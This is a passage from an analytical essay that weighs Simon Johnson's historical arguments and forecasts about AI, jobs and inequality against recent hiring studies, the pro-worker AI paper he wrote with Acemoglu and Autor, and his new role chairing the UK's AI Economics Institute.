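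The contrast is real, but more than technology changed. Johnson also mentions weaker unions, foreign competition and managers who had come to see workers as a cost to cut. He told EconoFact that automation accounts for perhaps 70 or 80 percent of the rise in inequality, but that figure comes from Acemoglu's statistical work with Restrepo and can't be derived from the history alone.

Cowen pointed out that productivity has grown slowly since 1973, which suggested to him that the trouble was too little technological progress. Johnson answered with what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technology", which replaces workers without raising productivity much. Their usual example is the supermarket self-checkout, which passes the cashier's work to unpaid customers. This answer is coherent, but it makes the theory hard to test, because flat wages would fit it whether productivity grew quickly or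 slowly. Testing it would require a separate measure of how much automation is so-so.

In 2023, Cowen suggested that most of the gains from AI would go to people other than its makers, because OpenAI was worth only about $30 billion. Johnson said the gains were "all up for grabs". AI companies' valuations have risen sharply since then.

### Can anyone steer technology?

At Brookings, Pritchett agreed with Johnson that policy shapes what people invent, but he blamed border controls for misdirecting invention. He said some of the world's scarcest talent goes into saving labour, one of its most abundant resources. He argued that companies work on self-driving trucks because American law keeps out people who would gladly drive ordinary ones. "False necessity is the mother of dumb invention," he said, and he proposed regulated schemes for temporary migrant work.

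Johnson shared the aim but worried about low-paid Americans, who had already been hurt by 40 years of automation. He asked how to bring in more migrant care workers while paying living wages to people already in the job. Pritchett replied that migration had had almost no effect on average American wages. Johnson accepted that this was true of recent decades, and said the remaining tension would ease if technology made less-skilled workers more productive, as it had in the northern states in the late nineteenth century.

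Pritchett then described a study by the economist Michael Clemens and co-authors of what happened after the United States ended a seasonal migration programme for farm workers in the 1960s. Farmers bought machines, switched crops and adopted tomatoes bred for mechanical picking, but American farm workers gained nothing. The study is better evidence than most of Johnson's cases that policy can redirect technology, because a specific change in the law came first. It should also make him cautious, since the new direction didn't help the workers who might have been expected to benefit.

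Clemens, who was in the audience, told Johnson that when economists hear that "we" should steer technology, they imagine an official who would have to know which inventions people will need in ten years. He asked which institutions had steered technology in the past. Johnson named trade unions, wider voting rights, food-safety rules and antitrust law, and later federal funding for science. He said he wasn't proposing central planning. He admitted that these counterweights are weaker today and that new policies take three to ten years, while AI moves much faster.

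Most of that list explains how workers got a better share of the gains, and little of it explains how anyone chose which machines to build. Johnson has better examples of people steering technology. He told the Carnegie Council about Edwin Chadwick, the Victorian reformer who promoted running water and sewers to stop disease from killing workers. At Brookings he cited the government subsidies that made solar and wind power much cheaper. Both efforts gave engineers a goal they could measure, while "more good jobs", which Johnson calls his bumper sticker, gives them much less guidance.

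He and Acemoglu also chose which transformations to write about, and nobody has counted how often the gains from new machines spread quickly. Their cases are enough to refute the idea that shared gains are automatic, and they show ways workers have missed out, from coercion to a shortage of new tasks. But they don't show how likely workers are to share in the gains from AI, even if Johnson is right that it is "substantially similar" to earlier machines in taking over routine tasks.

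The economist David Ricardo ran into this problem two centuries ago. Spinning machines had displaced workers who soon found jobs in weaving, and in 1819 he told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book retracting that view, probably because of what was happening to the weavers. The MIT Stone Center (2026) still uses this story as a lesson for AI, but Ricardo's first opinion was also based on a sound historical example, from the same industry and only a generation old.

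## Johnson's warnings about jobs and inequality against present-day data

History can't settle how workers will fare with AI, so it is better to test Johnson's forecasts against what employers have done since he made them. He has made many since December 2024, and some are much stronger claims than others.

### What Johnson predicted

On 7 December 2024, the day before his Nobel lecture, Johnson gave a keynote at a technology conference. In the transcript published by TMTPost (2024), he forecast that American productivity growth would stay roughly on trend for 10 to 20 years. He also expected the job market to polarise further "on our current trajectory", with gains at the top and more people pushed towards the bottom. He said women and younger workers were most at risk because they do more of the tasks AI is good at, but added that the studies behind this claim had not yet looked at who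 would move most easily into new work.

His warning in Stockholm the next day was harsher but conditional. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that automation without new tasks for humans would bring "a lot of unemployment, a lot of deskilling". Low unemployment would refute this only if new tasks had also failed to appear. Chalmers University of Technology's *Can AI build a fairer future?* reports that six days later, in Gothenburg, he named customer service and administration as vulnerable and worried that young people would lose the entry-level jobs in which they gain experience.

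In September 2025 Johnson was less worried about graduates. He told Carson Becker in a newsletter interview that the rise in graduate unemployment was probably temporary, and that AI would "almost surely" reinforce the advantages of a college education.

By April 2026 he sounded gloomier. In a Bloomberg interview republished by PropertyCasualty360, he predicted "a net loss of good jobs" on the current path, though not mass unemployment. He was struck that computer science students, told since childhood that coding would get them a job, were now finding that AI did it better. In June the Financial Times ran an interview with him, listed by the MIT Stone Center, under the headline "Nobody needs as many white-collar workers as they used to".

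In July he told Wong that the people "in the line of fire" included early-career white-collar workers and staff in information processing and compliance. He said AI could already handle much of a bank's customer service. In the 2024 keynote he had said the technology was not ready to replace customer service workers, and that he didn't know whether it would be ready in one year or ten.

Johnson's concern has therefore moved towards office workers, but less than the headlines suggest, because he was already worried about clerical work and young people in 2024. His view of young graduates has changed more, since he expected education to protect them as recently as September 2025. He is also still concerned about less educated workers. Traders Union's *UK AI institute chair warns companies are using AI*, a summary of the Financial Times interview, reports that he still expects people in the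 lower middle of the income distribution to suffer. Many clerical workers don't have degrees, so office workers and less educated workers overlap.

Most of these statements are hard to prove right or wrong because they describe a default path that he thinks people can change. If good jobs survive, he can say that companies changed course. His predictions about productivity growth and the absence of mass unemployment are easier to check. He told Bloomberg that AI would not need the 35 years electricity took to have its full effect, which seems to conflict with productivity staying on trend. He can hold both views if much of the automation is "so-so", and he said in the same interview that companies often adopt AI to get more control over the work, even if productivity barely grows.

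Johnson's warning about inequality between countries is the most speculative. In the 2024 keynote he forecast that inequality would rise both within and between countries. If AI spread from office work to manufacturing, he said, middle-income countries would find it much harder to keep growing, and global supply chains might pull some of them down. He admitted that AI had not yet reached many manufacturing jobs and said the pressure was 10 to 20 years away. The best evidence on jobs so far comes from rich countries, so it can't test this forecast.

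### Payroll and hiring records

Johnson's worry about young workers has the most support. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This is a relative gap, which employers can create by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

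Employment records show who has a job, but not why. Comparing more exposed jobs with less exposed ones removes the effect of causes that affect all young workers equally, such as a general slowdown, but not of causes that hit the exposed jobs harder, such as a slump in the software industry. In addition, exposure measures which tasks AI could do, so an employer with a highly exposed workforce may hardly use AI.

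The Banque de France reported a similar pattern in *Generative AI* (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Hiring can fall without a visible drop in headcount because new hires are a small part of the workforce and a company that stops recruiting shrinks slowly.

Statistics Canada was more sceptical, finding no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring had fallen in Canada too, but the decline extended to jobs with little exposure to AI. Looking only at the exposed jobs might therefore have led someone to blame AI for a much wider decline.

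Together these studies make it plausible that AI is closing some entry-level jobs, as Johnson feared in Gothenburg. They give less support to his forecast of a net loss of good jobs. To test that forecast, researchers would also have to count the good jobs AI creates, including those in occupations too new for the exposure measures to cover well.

### What happens when workers get AI tools

Studies inside companies can identify AI's effects more clearly. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant at different times, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant helped agents resolve 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with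 slightly lower quality.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives another example, a study by Chen and colleagues (2025) of food-delivery workers in China, who usually have to phone customers to get into a building. Workers with hearing impairments got worse reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 one delivery platform added a chatbot that turns the worker's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. The gap in reviews closed, and the hearing-impaired workers then outperformed the others, in line with their greater experience.

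These results favour Johnson's view that AI can help people who are not already at the top. But they measure how well people do their current jobs, not how many people the company will employ later. If agents resolve 15 percent more problems per hour, the company needs about 13 percent fewer hours for the same number of problems. Most of the agents received their AI assistant before ChatGPT existed, and today's models can do far more of the job alone. Johnson said in the 2024 keynote that teaching algorithms to help customer-service workers was a step towards letting the algorithms take over.

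AI can help inexperienced workers the most even as employers hire fewer of them. A study of workers at one company would measure the first effect but not the second, because its data leave out people who were never hired.

### The case for pro-worker AI

Johnson's answer is to build different tools. In their February 2026 paper for the Hamilton Project at Brookings, Johnson, Acemoglu and David Autor sort technologies into five types by their effect on workers.

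| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A device lets a medical technician read blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Ambiguous |
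| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need specialist installers | Rises | Yes |

Even a better tool can raise or lower workers' earnings, because faster work lowers prices. If the price of installing cable falls by more than output rises, electricians earn less.

The paper's main worked example is aircraft mechanics. The United States has 161,000 of them, and their median pay was $79,000 in 2024. They must be federally certified or work under a certified supervisor. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for them.

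The first tool guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through an inspection. Airlines would stop paying for expertise they no longer needed, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The second suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics and fills in their paperwork. It helps them take on harder problems but also lets novices compete with veterans. The third trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Almost nobody does that work yet, so the newcomers don't harm existing workers. Only this last tool is unambiguously pro-worker, and the paper acknowledges that such cases may be rare.

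New tasks are common. By one estimate, more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But much of the new work since 1980 has been professional, technical or managerial, and has often required far more education than the factory and office jobs that automation displaced. Creating new tasks therefore does not necessarily help the people who lost the old ones.

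The paper also argues that AI suits collaboration better than automation, because a tool must be almost flawless to replace an expert but can make mistakes and still be useful as an adviser. This was a reasonable argument about unreliable models, but it gets weaker as the models improve. Two months after the paper appeared, Johnson told Bloomberg that AI coded better than the students who had trained for it.

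### Why companies might build the wrong tools

Companies may not want pro-worker tools even if the tools make employees more productive, and the authors give several reasons why. One is that workers whose knowledge is essential to a profitable product can command higher pay than they would get elsewhere. Managers can capture some of that money by making those workers replaceable, even with technology that lowers total output, as long as shareholders' share grows enough to outweigh the lost output. The authors cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo suggesting that companies do aim automation at such well-paid tasks.

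Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies already know how to sell it to businesses, and start-ups build what those companies will buy. The paper also blames an ideology in computer science which holds that the field's highest goal is to build machines that can exceed all human capabilities.

These mechanisms are believable, but nobody has measured how much pro-worker AI is missing. The paper states that no authoritative estimates exist and relies on anecdotal evidence and an "informal assessment" of what companies are doing. The Hamilton Project abstract states that market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment". The working paper's abstract says only that they "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better.

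The paper considers nine policies. Governments could use their buying power in health care and education, hire AI experts, fund research on how people and AI work together, and run prize competitions. They could also enforce antitrust law, give workers more say, restrict companies' use of workers' expertise as training data, and loosen licensing rules, such as those that stop nurses from doing some of a doctor's work. Health care is a promising place to start because public insurance programmes pay for 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion in US health spending.

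The remaining policy is tax reform. The authors say that American companies face much heavier taxes when they hire people than when they invest in algorithms to automate the same work. They would equalise the marginal tax rates on labour, equipment and software. Johnson told Bloomberg that payroll tax, the main tax on lower-paid workers, would need to come down.

This reform would remove an artificial reason to replace people, whether or not the rest of the theory is right. But a higher tax on software would fall on the tool that trains spacecraft mechanics as well as the one that replaces aircraft mechanics. Cutting payroll tax avoids that problem, though the government would have to raise the money elsewhere.

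### Can anyone tell which AI will help?

Joshua Gans doubts it in his review of the paper. He points to a tension between making workers more capable and making their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that spreads it makes it less so. He compares expertise-levelling AI with education. Mass literacy removed the premium once earned by the few people who could read, yet nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers.

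The tension can be resolved, because a skill can spread and still gain value if demand for it grows faster than the number of people who have it. The authors' example is data science, a job title that dates from 2008. By 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median pay of $113,000. But this defence makes the label depend on future demand, which a designer can't know when building the tool. That supports Gans's larger point that the consequences of technologies are hard to predict.

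The paper's examples support his view. One is an AI assistant for cleaners that explains tasks and checks the finished work, developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. The authors guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They write that the difference is "intention rather than technology", and they can't say which model will win. Another example is an AI aid for teachers, which they call pro-worker because it might let teachers do more sophisticated work. Gans replies that it might equally let more people teach. The authors say in an endnote that this tool does not exist yet, although in the main text they describe all five of their examples as prototypes or products already in the field.

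Ride-hailing shows how hard it is to tell whether a technology is pro-worker, even in hindsight. The authors count about 289,000 American taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018, while the drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the national average. They decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, though they acknowledge that it opened the job to far more people.

Gans also dismisses the policies as a "laundry list" with no clear link to any market failure. That is too harsh on the tax proposal, which addresses a specific distortion, but fair to several of the others. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against an attack by The Economist, which Jacobin attributes to his challenge to Big Tech's power, but it also calls his proposals "all too vague".

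The authors' best answer is that governments don't have to pick the winning tools. They can set a goal, such as helping nurses treat more patients, and let developers compete for a prize or a contract. They can also pay for research, which the authors say is needed because some combinations of people and AI do worse than either alone. In June 2026, in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained*, Johnson defined pro-worker AI more simply as "deploying AI in a way that increases the demand for human expertise". Researchers can check whether a tool has done this by looking at hiring and pay after it is in use, so governments could expand what works without having predicted it. This would still come too late for some of the workers in the experiments that failed.

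### The AI Economics Institute

Johnson now has a chance to collect that kind of evidence. On 8 June 2026 the British government announced the AI Economics Institute, a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with Johnson as chair. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), it will study AI's effects on productivity, jobs and growth, and whether the gains are broadly shared. It will not set policy, which remains the job of government departments.

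The UK government's research plan, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), includes several of Johnson's questions, such as what the conditions for pro-worker AI are and how AI divides income between capital and labour. It also criticises existing estimates for focusing on exposure to AI instead of actual use, which is the main weakness of the hiring studies. It describes evidence of productivity effects on companies or the whole economy as limited, so Johnson's modest forecast has not been contradicted but remains largely untested.

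The institute has taken over the government's Future of Work Unit, which had worked with the government's AI Security Institute on a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes the study, which used a representative sample of the British workforce. The June documents set out research plans but give no new estimates of AI's effect on jobs.

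Much of the data the institute needs belongs to companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a joint statement with the government, committing to "close collaboration" and to sharing insights about how people in Britain use AI. The statement doesn't list any datasets they must hand over. Thirty-three organisations, including Microsoft, also agreed to share information about AI in their workplaces, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. Companies that volunteer may have better results to report, so their experience may not be representative.

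Johnson, a prominent critic of large technology companies, therefore leads a body that works closely with them. Nine months before the announcement, he told Becker that nobody wanted to stand up to the technology sector because it was too powerful. Working with the companies is reasonable, since only they can see in detail what people use their models for. But it gives them some influence over what the institute can learn, and the government has promised to publish only "selected analysis".

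The government's aims may constrain Johnson more than the companies do. It announced the institute at a summit on adopting AI, alongside more than £200 million to help make Britain the fastest adopter in the G7. In April, Johnson had praised Britain for wanting useful applications with safeguards that create at least as many jobs as they destroy, and said "we could be more careful". He will also lead a new prize for British organisations that help workers adapt to AI or use it to create jobs. If the institute finds that rapid adoption is depriving young people of first jobs, Johnson, as its chair, will have to tell a government that has promised to speed up adoption.
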